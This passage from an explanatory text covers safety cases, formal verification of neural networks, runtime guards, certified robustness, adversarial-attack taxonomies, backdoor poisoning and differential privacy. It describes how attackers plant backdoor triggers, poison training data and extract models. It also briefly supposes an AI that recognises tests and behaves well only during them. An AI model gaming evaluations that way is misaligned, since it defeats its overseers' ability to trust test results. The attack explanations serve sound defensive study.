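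Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and other industries often base this decision on a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A common format has a main claim at the top, more specific claims below it, evidence for each of these at the bottom, and arguments that connect the levels. For the braking car, the main claim might be that it hits a stationary obstacle less than once in a million hours on dry roads. Four claims could support it:

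- If the distance estimates are correct, the controller brakes in time. (Evidence: the proof and the bound on processing time.)
- The brakes slow the car by at least 7 metres per second every second. (Evidence: measurements on a track.)
- The network reports obstacles too late in no more than a stated share of approaches. (Evidence: tests on a representative sample.)
- The software in the cars is the software that the engineers tested. (Evidence: records of the development process.)

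Once the argument is written down, critics can look for gaps. For example, they might object that nothing in this list prevents a driver from setting out in snow. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a doubt a defeater, and they want engineers to record every defeater and either refute it or openly accept the remaining risk. They consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers in this work.

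They also distinguish how safe the system is from how confident anyone can be in that judgement. Doubts add up across a safety case. If the engineers are 95% sure of each of the four claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%.

The third claim is the weakest because it depends on a learned component. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, random testing and attempts to provoke bad behaviour give "very low confidence" in such components. They recommend adding a simple guard that engineers can verify thoroughly. In the braking car, a radar could trigger the brakes whenever something solid is within stopping distance, whatever the network reports. This works only when checking an answer is easier than producing it. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby object to the growing focus on "safe AI" and argue that engineers should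 aim for the safe use of AI within a larger system.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models, for use in both companies' own decisions and government regulation. *Safety Cases* (2024) divides the argument into two stages. Developers first argue that no single subsystem, such as an AI agent together with a program that monitors its output, is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone. They then argue that interactions between subsystems are also unlikely to cause one.

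*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a specific safety case for an AI agent that developers train to be honest by having AI systems argue against each other. The case depends on four claims: that the agent has become good at debating, that good debating implies it is mostly honest, that it will stay about as honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. The paper also lists open problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument became compelling. Making the claims and gaps explicit is useful because a researcher who doubts that good debaters are honest can challenge the second claim directly.

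Lee and colleagues doubt that the traditional form of safety case suits AI. An aircraft's designers know what each part is for, whereas a model's developers discover many of its abilities after training it. Developers also often lack an agreed standard of correct behaviour, so they argue instead that a new system is no worse than an existing one, which may never have had a safety case of its own. Lee and colleagues still want developers to use safety cases, but to update them continually as they learn more about a model.

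A company that writes a safety case for its own product is looking for reasons to call it safe, and defeaters help only if somebody independent has the time and access to find them. Safety engineers also developed safety cases mainly for complicated machines that do not work against their testers. The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that developers will need other arguments as models improve, and that it was not yet obvious how to rule out certain threats from AI systems with sophisticated strategic abilities. If such a system could recognise a test and behave well only during it, even a very long record of good test results would be weak evidence about what it does afterwards.

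## Safety properties of systems with learned components

The safety case for the braking car depends on a claim about its neural network, and testing supports that claim only weakly. Proof can give stronger support when a network's inputs are a few measured quantities, such as speeds and distances. An engineer can then write down which outputs are wrong for which inputs, and a program called a verifier can search a whole range of inputs for violations.

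### Bounding a network's outputs

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results to a constant. In many networks, it then replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU.

Suppose a network with two neurons decides how hard the car brakes. Its input is the gap d in metres, and its output y is the share of full braking force:

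h₁ = max(0, 30 − d)

h₂ = max(0, 20 − d)

y = (h₁ − h₂)/10

The network does not brake when the gap is 30 metres or more, brakes at half force at 25 metres, and brakes at full force at 20 metres or less. An engineer wants a proof that it uses at least half force at every gap from 0 to 25 metres.

The crudest verifier works out a range for each neuron separately. Here h₁ lies between 5 and 30 and h₂ between 0 and 20, so y lies between (5 − 20)/10 = −1.5 and (30 − 0)/10 = 3. These bounds on y are correct but useless, because the lower one combines the lowest h₁, which occurs at 25 metres, with the highest h₂, which occurs at 0 metres, and the distance can't be both at once.

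A better verifier splits the problem according to whether each neuron's total is positive. The total for h₁ is positive throughout the range, so only h₂ needs two cases:

- If the gap is at most 20 metres, y = ((30 − d) − (20 − d))/10 = 1.
- If the gap is between 20 and 25 metres, h₂ is zero and y = (30 − d)/10, which is at least 0.5.

The property therefore holds. If the engineer had asked for 60% of full force, the second case would have produced a counterexample at 25 metres.

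Each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could need 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid splitting where they can, for example by enclosing a neuron between straight lines. Between 0 and 25 metres, h₂ never exceeds 0.8(25 − d), the line that joins its values at the two ends. Putting this into the formula for y gives

y ≥ (30 − d − 0.8(25 − d))/10 = 1 − 0.02d

which is at least 0.5 over the whole range, so one calculation replaces both cases. In a large network the errors of many such lines add up, and the verifier has to split some neurons after all.

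### The ACAS Xu networks

Verification first became practical for a real application with ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which worried them because memory is scarce in certified aircraft electronics. They trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for a weak or strong turn to either side.

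Engineers had checked earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts infinitely many inputs between any two that they test. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a verifier that could check all of them. It temporarily lets a neuron's output differ from the value its total input implies, then corrects the mismatch. It splits the neuron into separate cases only after five corrections. Often, only about a tenth of the neurons had to be split.

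The verifier proved that none of the 42 networks tested ever advises "clear of conflict" in specified situations with the other aircraft directly ahead. Checking another property, about a distant and much slower aircraft, took more than four days of computing. The verifier proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on four. It also found an input for which one network contradicted the table, and the developers planned to remove this fault by retraining.

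Thirty-five of the 36 networks checked violated a further property, which requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring option when the other aircraft is far away. The developers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the danger has passed. A counterexample shows that a network does not meet its specification, but the engineers still have to decide which of the two to change.

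These proofs cover only the networks' advice, and an aircraft might still collide with another while following advice that looks correct. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the advice keeps aircraft apart.

### What verifiers can settle now

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool earns points for a proof or a valid counterexample. In 2026 the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The best results on four sets of problems were:

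| What the network does | Numbers in its input | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft how to turn (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Certifies states of a controlled system as safe | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Supports maintenance of aircraft equipment | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classifies small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within the 116-second limit per problem, though some of these problems had taken days in 2017. The second row covers the system's motion as well as the network. Its property is that the region the network marks as safe contains no forbidden state, and that the system never leaves this region once inside. This is an invariant like the one in the braking proof, except that training produced it and a verifier has to check it.

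The overall success rate of 94% is weak evidence about neural networks in general, because participants propose many of the problems and vote on which ones belong in the main track. The best tool solved 38 of 60 photograph problems that one researcher had picked to include many hard ones.

Verifiers also contain mistakes. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, yet eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The worst had 955, which its developer blames on a late bug. The second-placed tool had none, although its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The judges usually don't know the right answer, so if a tool wrongly claims a proof and no rival finds a counterexample, the error goes unnoticed. The organisers therefore want tools eventually to output proofs that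 a separate program can check.

Rounding adds a smaller uncertainty. Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but the computer in the aircraft rounds at every step, so the two may give different results very close to the limit.

### Why pictures resist specification

A typical property for the photograph classifiers is that the network gives the same answer for a particular picture as long as no colour value in it changes by more than a small amount. A later section covers this property, called robustness. It is weaker than it may seem, because it compares a picture with slightly altered copies and does not define what any picture shows.

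To prove that the braking car's network reports every pedestrian, engineers would need a specification in the form of a formula that separates pictures with a pedestrian from all others. As explained earlier, nobody can write such a formula. If engineers had one, they could use it in place of the network.

Some researchers describe the changes in a picture in physical terms, such as how far the camera moves. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, the task is to check whether a network still recognises an object when a robot's camera moves a tiny distance indoors, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. At 14 metres per second, the braking car travels 1.4 metres between two pictures, which is 140,000 times as far.

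Another approach uses a second network to generate a camera image of a vehicle from the vehicle's distance and a few other numbers. A verifier can then examine the two networks together, with the distance as an input, so the correct answer is known for every image. The best tools in the competition settled 20 of 21 problems of this kind. But the proof covers only images that the second network can generate. If that network never generates a mattress on the road, for example, the proof does not cover that case, and nobody can prove that the network generates everything a real camera might see.

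In practice, the training examples serve as the specification. They are always incomplete, and a network may learn the wrong rule from them. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a system that was meant to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background. A network can make this kind of mistake even if every training picture is labelled correctly.

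### Stating the property for the whole car

An engineer can still define the bad state for the whole car without mentioning pictures, but to use the braking proof, the engineer needs an assumption about the network's estimates. Suppose the estimate never exceeds the true gap by more than e metres. The controller in the proof kept its speed when the true gap was at least 21 metres (ignoring processing time). If it now requires an *estimated* gap of at least 21 + e metres, the true gap is still at least 21 metres and the proof still holds. If e is 2, for example, the threshold is 23 metres.

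*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing down such assumptions for every boundary between a learned component and an ordinary one. This makes the remaining problem smaller and clearer. Testers can measure how often the network's estimate is more than 2 metres too high on a dry road in daylight, instead of asking whether the network understands traffic. But the proof requires that this never happens, and testing gives only a rate. When the network misses an obstacle completely, the error may be tens of metres, which is more than any reasonable threshold allows.

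The network should also be able to output "unknown", because a forced choice between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" would hide its uncertainty from the controller while there is still time to act on it. Suppose the network detects an object 100 metres ahead but cannot identify it. A car travelling at 14 metres per second needs 21 metres to stop, so the network has more than five seconds to try again to identify the object before the car must brake. The National Academies suggest that the car should slow down in the meantime, which gives the network more time.

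A network can give a wrong answer with high confidence. It may have learned to represent only the features that separate the kinds of objects in its training data, so it can represent a new kind of object much like a familiar one. A program meant to detect unfamiliar inputs has the same weakness if it relies on those features.

### Guards, and what they need to see

If nobody can show that the network is nearly always right, the car needs protection for the times when it is wrong. A common arrangement, known as Simplex, resembles the supervised driving program described earlier. When a monitor detects danger, it switches control from the learned controller to a simpler one that engineers have verified.

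*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) contrasts two approaches to learned components. In what it calls the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to make the component itself good enough through careful training, restrictions and automated examination. Engineers who take the dependability perspective assume that the component will sometimes fail, and surround it with other parts that prevent its failures from doing harm.

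They prefer the second, based on how engineers assure other critical systems. Engineers can try to avoid faults, tolerate them, or recover after a failure. Avoiding faults to the level aviation requires takes a nearly complete understanding of how a system works, since testing can't demonstrate such low failure rates. Nobody understands a large network that well, so Bloomfield and Rushby rule out fault avoidance as the main strategy for learned components. Tolerating faults is easier, because the guard only has to recognise a dangerous situation and do something safe.

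A guard requires a clear definition of danger and a safe action to take. A train can stop if its signals fail, and a car can usually stop too. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its guard has to hand control to a system that can keep it flying.

Bloomfield and Rushby themselves raise the most serious objection to guards. A guard that prevents collisions has to know where the other vehicles are, which is hard to determine in traffic without machine learning. Engineers then face the same problem in the guard that they had moved out of the controller. The operational design domain raises this problem too. If a car may drive only on motorways in daylight and good weather, something has to detect fog, and the National Academies point out that a learned fog detector will also make mistakes.

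The objection is weaker when the guard's task is easier than the network's. The network may have to distinguish a pedestrian about to cross from one waiting for a bus, whereas the radar guard only has to detect something solid, which often requires no training. But a guard that brakes for every metal bridge that reflects its signal causes the ghost braking described earlier. Adding a network to interpret the radar could reduce these false alarms, but it would bring back the original problem because the guard would then also rely on a learned component.

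Using several different sensors helps, but how much it helps depends on whether they fail together. Suppose a camera-based neural network and a radar-based guard each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if all the misses happen in heavy rain, which affects 1% of approaches, and each device misses 10% of obstacles in that rain, each still misses one in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses within the rain are independent, both now miss the same obstacle one time in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

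Bloomfield and Rushby therefore describe a spectrum of safety cases that rely to varying degrees on the quality of the learned components, without claiming that engineers can always avoid trusting them. A guard that uses some machine learning can have a simpler guard of its own, and so on down to one that uses none. They also suggest dividing the operating conditions into very small domains, in which less can go wrong with perception.

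Sifakis considers his target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour "currently impossible to achieve" with AI components. Even if he is right about the components, a car can fail less often than they do, but only to the extent that its guard works when they fail.

### When passing a hard test proves little

Engineers often save effort by testing only the most difficult case. The braking formula shows why this works for ordinary controllers. A car that stops in time from 14 metres per second with a gap of 21 metres also does so from any lower speed or with any larger gap, because the distance it needs only grows with speed. More generally, suppose that whenever a test t is at least as hard as a test t′,

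P(t) ⇒ P(t′)

where P(t) means that the system passes t. One pass at the hardest point then covers everything easier.

The simulator experiments described earlier undermine this assumption for self-driving software, since a car could pass at a busy junction and fail at the same junction with fewer vehicles. A person would find the quieter junction easier, but the difficulty for a network may depend on how closely the scene resembles its training examples, and an almost empty junction could resemble them less than a busy one.

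Testing takes much more work when passing a hard test doesn't guarantee passing easier ones. Suppose testers describe a junction by four quantities, such as the speed of an approaching lorry, and divide each into ten levels. If difficulty increases with all four, they need to test only the hardest combination. Otherwise there are 10,000 combinations, and a pass at one level doesn't guarantee a pass slightly above or below it. Hard tests are still a good way to look for failures.

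Where the inputs are numbers, engineers may be able to prove the missing assumption. They can give a verifier two copies of a network, one facing an easier situation than the other, and check whether the copy in the easier situation can ever do worse. This is a 2-safety property, like the alarm example in the section on security. The competition's new specification language can express comparisons between copies of a network, and Ladner and colleagues list a set of 50 problems on "monotonic" ACAS Xu networks. For cameras, the lack of a specification again prevents such a proof, because nobody can define how to rank pictures by difficulty.

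### What a road record adds

Testing a car on public roads avoids one weakness of simulated tests, because the car meets situations as often as they occur in real traffic. It also tests the whole car, including its guards. The result is a comparison of crash rates, and its precision depends on the number of crashes.

Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis has four crashes with injuries over a distance in which human drivers on the same roads would have had 20. The best estimate is a reduction of 80%. Because four is a small number, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 49% to about 95%. This would still be good evidence that the taxis cause fewer injuries than human drivers.

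It would be much weaker evidence about deaths. If human drivers would have caused an average of 0.5 deaths over that distance, and the taxis caused none, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the taxis' death rate of six times the human rate. A drop in injuries may not come with a drop in deaths, because a car could avoid many low-speed collisions and still have a rare fault at high speed.

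A taxi fleet that stays in sunny cities and off motorways should also be compared with human drivers in similar conditions, not with a national average that includes icy country roads. Crash records also can't show which component prevented crashes. Engineers who replace the network need to know whether the old one was safe by itself or often needed the guard to correct it, so they should count how often the guard intervenes.

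### Standards for cars and aircraft

Traditional safety standards concentrate on parts that break and software that departs from its specification. A neural network can overlook a child in a raincoat even when neither fault is present. ISO 21448, the car industry standard that SMIRK's designers followed, covers hazards like this, where a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, relies on safety cases, according to the National Academies.

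Aviation has a stricter tradition, in which developers trace every piece of software back to a requirement. This is difficult when the software's behaviour is learned from examples. European regulators use the term "learning assurance" for the evidence that a training process produced what its developers intended, including evidence about the data. ARP6983/ED-324, a joint project of the American and European standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, covers the process for developing and approving aircraft systems that contain machine learning.

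Formal proof has a clearer role in aviation, partly because some of the networks are small and take measurements as input. The European regulator EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a report on formal methods for learning assurance in 2023. The maintenance networks in the table above come from Collins, and seven tools settled all 62 problems about them. A carmaker cannot do the same for a pedestrian detector, however strict its standard is, until someone finds a way to specify what the detector must do.

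## Security properties of learned models

Most formal security guarantees for learned models limit how much an attacker can change a model's answers. Nobody can specify the correct answer for every picture a pedestrian detector might receive, but engineers can specify this limit because it only requires comparing the detector's own answers, for example on a picture and on a slightly altered copy.

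*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI security as resilience to intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, which preserves its confidentiality, integrity and availability. The paper illustrates the difference between accidents and attacks with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental errors, but an attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that also depends on a secret key. Similarly, a neural network detector that copes well with rain, dirt and random specks may still fail on an image that someone has deliberately altered.

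### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to violate. For models that make predictions, such as the braking car's network, it uses the three classical aims but calls confidentiality "privacy". This includes the secrecy of the model itself, so copying a network's internal numbers violates privacy even if no person's data leak. For generative models, which produce text, images or other content, the report adds misuse as a fourth category.

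| Violation | Attacks during training | Attacks during use |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Poisoned data that teach the model wrong answers | Altered inputs that the model gets wrong |
| Privacy | Poisoned data that make a later leak easier | Queries that reveal training data or the model's internals |
| Availability | Poisoned data that ruin the model's accuracy | Inputs that are expensive to process |
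| Misuse (generative models) | Poisoned data that plant a way around restrictions | Requests that get around restrictions |

The taxonomy also classifies attackers by what they control and what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the answers. Black-box attackers are weaker, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an input that a classifier gets wrong. Attackers can also train a substitute network and find inputs that it gets wrong, which the real network often gets wrong too. A carmaker therefore gains little security from keeping its network secret.

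Cryptographers have exact definitions of what an attacker must not achieve, while for learned models such definitions exist for only some violations. The report also states that cryptography has formal security proofs and machine learning lacks them. This overstates the difference, since the ciphers in common use also rest on unproven assumptions, as explained earlier.

### Robustness around one picture

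To rule out adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that a model gets wrong, an engineer has to define "slightly". One common measure of the change from picture x to picture x′ is

‖x′ − x‖ = √((x′₁ − x₁)² + (x′₂ − x₂)² + …)

where the sum runs over all the numbers in the picture, each on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a sense of this scale. With a distance of 1, an attacker could change one number by its full range of 255 brightness levels, 100 numbers by 25 levels each, or 1,000 numbers by 8.

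Let F(x) be the network's answer for picture x, and let y be the correct answer. The network is locally robust around x, with radius r, if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r ⇒ F(x′) = y

for every picture x′. This is an ordinary safety property that a tester can check one run at a time. The picture x and its label y are fixed in advance, so a run is bad if its input lies within r of x and its output is not y.

Local robustness around a thousand test pictures doesn't cover the next picture the car takes. *Global* robustness covers all pictures, including those without a label, by requiring that any two pictures within r of each other get the same answer. Refuting this requirement takes two runs with nearby inputs and different answers, so global robustness is a 2-safety hyperproperty, like the alarm requirement.

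Taken literally, global robustness is impossible for any useful network. Suppose a picture consists of a single brightness value, and the network answers "obstacle" below 0.5 and "clear" otherwise. The values 0.49 and 0.51 are very close but get different answers. More generally, a series of tiny changes can turn any picture into any other, so if no tiny change may alter the answer, the network must give every picture the same answer.

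*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution, which is to let the network abstain. The network may then give different answers for two nearby pictures if it abstains on at least one of them. In the one-number example, a network that abstains from 0.45 to 0.55 is globally robust with a radius of 0.1, because any "obstacle" value and any "clear" value are more than 0.1 apart.

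### Attacks and certificates

Engineers can test local robustness by attacking the network. If the best known attack succeeds on 40% of the test pictures, the network is robust on *at most* 60% of them, since a better attack may succeed on more. The field's history gives good reason to expect a better attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite one paper that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 defences. In each case, the inventors had tested their defences against weaker attacks.

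Three approaches have reportedly held up better. In adversarial training, engineers generate adversarial examples and add them to the training data with the correct labels. Formal verification uses the verifiers described in the last section. Randomised smoothing can be applied to much larger networks and produces a certificate, which is a guarantee that no input within a stated distance changes the answer.

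To smooth a network, an engineer makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to every number in each copy, runs the network on all of them, and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the most common answer has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed answer stays the same for every change smaller than

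R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, that has a share p of the curve below it. Suppose σ is 0.5, and the braking car's network answers "pedestrian" on 90% of the noisy copies and "clear" on the other 10%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the radius is

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The proof is based on the worst-case network that fits these probabilities. Suppose an attacker moves the picture a distance s in some direction. The worst-case network has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction and labels everything beyond it "clear". Because 90% of the noisy copies fall on the near side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the original picture. If s is less than 0.64, the moved picture is still on the near side, and so are more than half of its noisy copies.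 Any other network with the same probabilities does at least as well.

The proof makes no assumptions about the network's structure, so the method works for networks too large for most verifiers. The method also gives the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone.

Nobody can calculate those probabilities exactly for a large network, so engineers estimate them from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, this procedure certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ, because a small share of all possible noisy copies could still get a different answer.

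### How much engineers can certify

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and whose certificate reaches that radius. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3 in 2019. They certified a sample of 500 pictures, so the 49% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

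A low noise level is best for certifying small radii and a high one for large radii, so using a single level for all pictures is a compromise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) improves on this by training a second network to choose the noise level for each picture. An attacker could alter the picture to change this network's choice, so the method smooths the second network too and certifies its choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii, and their chances of error add up.

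On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their certified accuracy at radii between 0.5 and 1 was 16% to 20% higher, in relative terms, than that of earlier methods that vary the noise. (A relative gain of 20% would turn 40% into 48%.) They also report gains of about 9% to 17% on ImageNet, with roughly 60% more computing for each answer.

Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture, whereas the braking car takes a new picture every tenth of a second. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling by calculating how noise passes through an approximation of the network, and reports certification almost ten times as fast as standard smoothing. Even so, certificates are more practical for evaluating a network before release than for checking each picture on the road.

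The certified radii are also small. A change of 0.64 spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 numbers in a typical ImageNet picture alters each by less than half a brightness level.

### When a certificate protects the car

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may give users a false sense of security. A certificate shows only that nearby inputs get the same answer, which may be wrong. Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and gives one fixed answer with probability 0.75. Every input gets a certificate, although the classifier is useless. An adversarial example can also get a certificate if it lies far enough inside the region of wrong answers. If the car's network outputs "clear" with a certified radius of 0.64, the road may be clear, or an attacker may have altered the picture by more than 0.64.

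This objection is weaker when an engineer knows how much the attacker can change. Suppose the attacker can move a picture by at most 0.5, and the picture that reaches the network has a certificate of 0.64. The original picture is then within the certified region, so the network would have given the same answer, right or wrong, without the attack.

Real attackers seldom keep to such limits. Somebody who puts stickers on a road sign changes a small part of the picture a great deal. Rotating or shifting a picture changes many of its pixel values, though it would hardly matter to a person. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector was uncertain about, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, most produced by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring an image. The mathematical distance is convenient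 for proofs, but an engineer who relies on it has to explain why someone attacking the car could not make larger changes.

Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers, because they reveal where not to look for adversarial examples. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### Adversarial examples and reproducible tests

According to Sifakis, a more basic problem is that adversarial examples contradict the requirements for rigorous testing. He considers a picture that the network classifies correctly and an altered copy that it misclassifies. Because the oracle cannot tell the pictures apart, he treats the two tests as equivalent. Their scores differ, however, which violates reproducibility.

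This doesn't follow from his own definition. P is true of the run on t₁ and false of the run on t₂, so the tests are not equivalent and need not be equally efficient or have similar scores.

The argument can be repaired by comparing inputs without looking at the network's answers. Call two test sets indistinguishable if their pictures can be paired so that the oracle cannot tell any picture from its partner. Then require indistinguishable test sets to have nearly equal efficiency, and test sets with nearly equal efficiency to have similar scores. (Exactly equal efficiency would be too strict, because a long series of invisible changes can lead from a pedestrian to an empty road, and every picture along the way would have to be equally efficient.)

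Let T₁ be 1,000 ordinary pictures and T₂ an adversarial copy of each. An undefended network might score 95% on T₁ and close to zero on T₂, although the oracle cannot tell the two sets apart. In this version of the argument, the results do conflict with reproducibility, and a larger sample would not remove the conflict.

Sifakis suggests relaxing the requirement if researchers can find statistical criteria for what causes adversarial examples. That could work for accidental failures. If one ordinary picture in 10,000 happens to have the same effect as an adversarial example, two large random samples will contain about the same share of such pictures, and the model will score similarly on both. Relaxing the requirement does not help when an attacker chooses the pictures.

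Certificates partly solve this problem by limiting how far a classifier's score can fall when another tester alters the pictures. One of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers got 57% of its ImageNet test pictures right, and for 37% of the pictures it was certified to stay right under any change smaller than a distance of 1. It would therefore still get at least 37% right if another tester changed every picture by less than that distance.

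### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also violate a network's integrity by changing the examples it learns from. In a backdoor attack, the network learns from poisoned examples to give a particular answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. Ordinary test pictures don't contain the trigger, so the network's accuracy on them looks normal. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that backdoors can't be distinguished from natural features of the data without further assumptions about the attack.

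Some defences against poisoning come with a guarantee. In one, engineers divide the training examples into separate groups, train a network on each group, and take a vote among the networks. Suppose there are 100 networks, and 70 answer "pedestrian" while 30 answer "clear". If each example's group depends only on the example itself, each poisoned example can influence only one network. An attacker who adds 19 examples can therefore change at most 19 votes, which leaves "pedestrian" ahead by 51 to 49, but an attacker who adds 20 might force a tie.

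This guarantee compares the model's answers after two training runs, one with the poisoned examples and one without. It doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, but it assumes a limit on how many examples the attacker controls. That limit is hard to justify for data from the internet. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of those addresses and replace their content. The publisher of a dataset can issue a cryptographic fingerprint of each file so that users can check whether it has changed since, but this does not help if the file was already poisoned when the publisher found it.

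Models that keep learning after their release are easier to poison. For example, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of releasing it, after users had taught it to misbehave.

### Differential privacy

A model can reveal its training data even if nobody breaks into the computer that stores the data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses the model's answers to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data come from patients with a rare disease, membership alone reveals a diagnosis. Encrypting the data during training does not prevent this, because the leak comes from the finished model.

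Differential privacy limits such leaks. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record. M is ε-differentially private if

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S)

for every such pair D and D′ and every set S of possible results. In words, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0 the probabilities would have to be equal, as in probabilistic noninterference, and the model could not learn anything from the data. A common variant adds a small number δ to the right-hand side, which allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability.

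Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna's record was in the training data. The odds are 1 to 1. Seeing the model can multiply these odds by at most e^ε, which for ε = 1 is about 2.72. The probability can therefore rise to at most

e/(1 + e) ≈ 73%

however clever the attacker is and whatever else the attacker knows about the other records. If the attacker had started at 1%, the limit would be about 2.7%.

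A simple survey shows how a procedure can meet this limit. A carmaker wants to know what share of drivers has visited a cancer clinic, and each driver's car gives the true answer with a probability of 73% and the false answer otherwise. A "yes" from Anna's car is about 2.7 times as likely if she has visited the clinic as if she has not, so it raises a 50% suspicion that she has to 73%. The carmaker can still estimate the overall share from the share of "yes" reports, which would be about 32% if 10% of drivers had visited the clinic. For neural networks, the most widely used method, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can influence a training step and adds random noise to the step.

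The same inequality gives some protection against poisoning, since one poisoned record cannot change the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of e^ε. Both protections usually reduce accuracy, and developers often choose a large ε to limit the loss. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US census, which used ε = 19.61. At this value, the attacker's odds could in theory grow by a factor of more than 300 million, so the formula alone guarantees almost no protection.

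The actual leak may be much smaller, because the mathematical analysis assumes the worst case. Auditors can estimate it by inserting conspicuous made-up records into the training data and measuring how well an attack detects them in the finished model. This gives only a minimum for the leak, because a better attack may succeed where this one fails, as with tests of robustness.

### What differential privacy does not cover

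The definition protects single records, and a person may have contributed many. For a group of k records, the factor becomes e^(kε). With ε = 1, the factor for a family of four who contributed one record each is e⁴, or about 55, which allows a 50% suspicion to rise to 98%. A driver whose car supplied a thousand pictures gets hardly any protection unless the engineers define a "record" as all the pictures from one driver. Reusing the same data has a similar effect. Two models trained on the same records with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of 2, which allows a 50% suspicion to rise to 88%.

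Differential privacy also does not protect facts about the training data as a whole. If a tenth of the drivers have visited a cancer clinic, the survey is supposed to reveal this. An attacker may want such a figure, for example to learn what share of a company's customers belongs to a certain group. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of attack property inference and cite several papers in which differential privacy failed to prevent it.

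The guarantee also does not protect the model itself. Someone who sends a model enough queries may be able to build another that behaves much like it. The copy spares its owner the cost of training, and the owner can also study it with white-box access to prepare attacks on the original. Companies can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious ones, but a well-resourced attacker can get around both measures.

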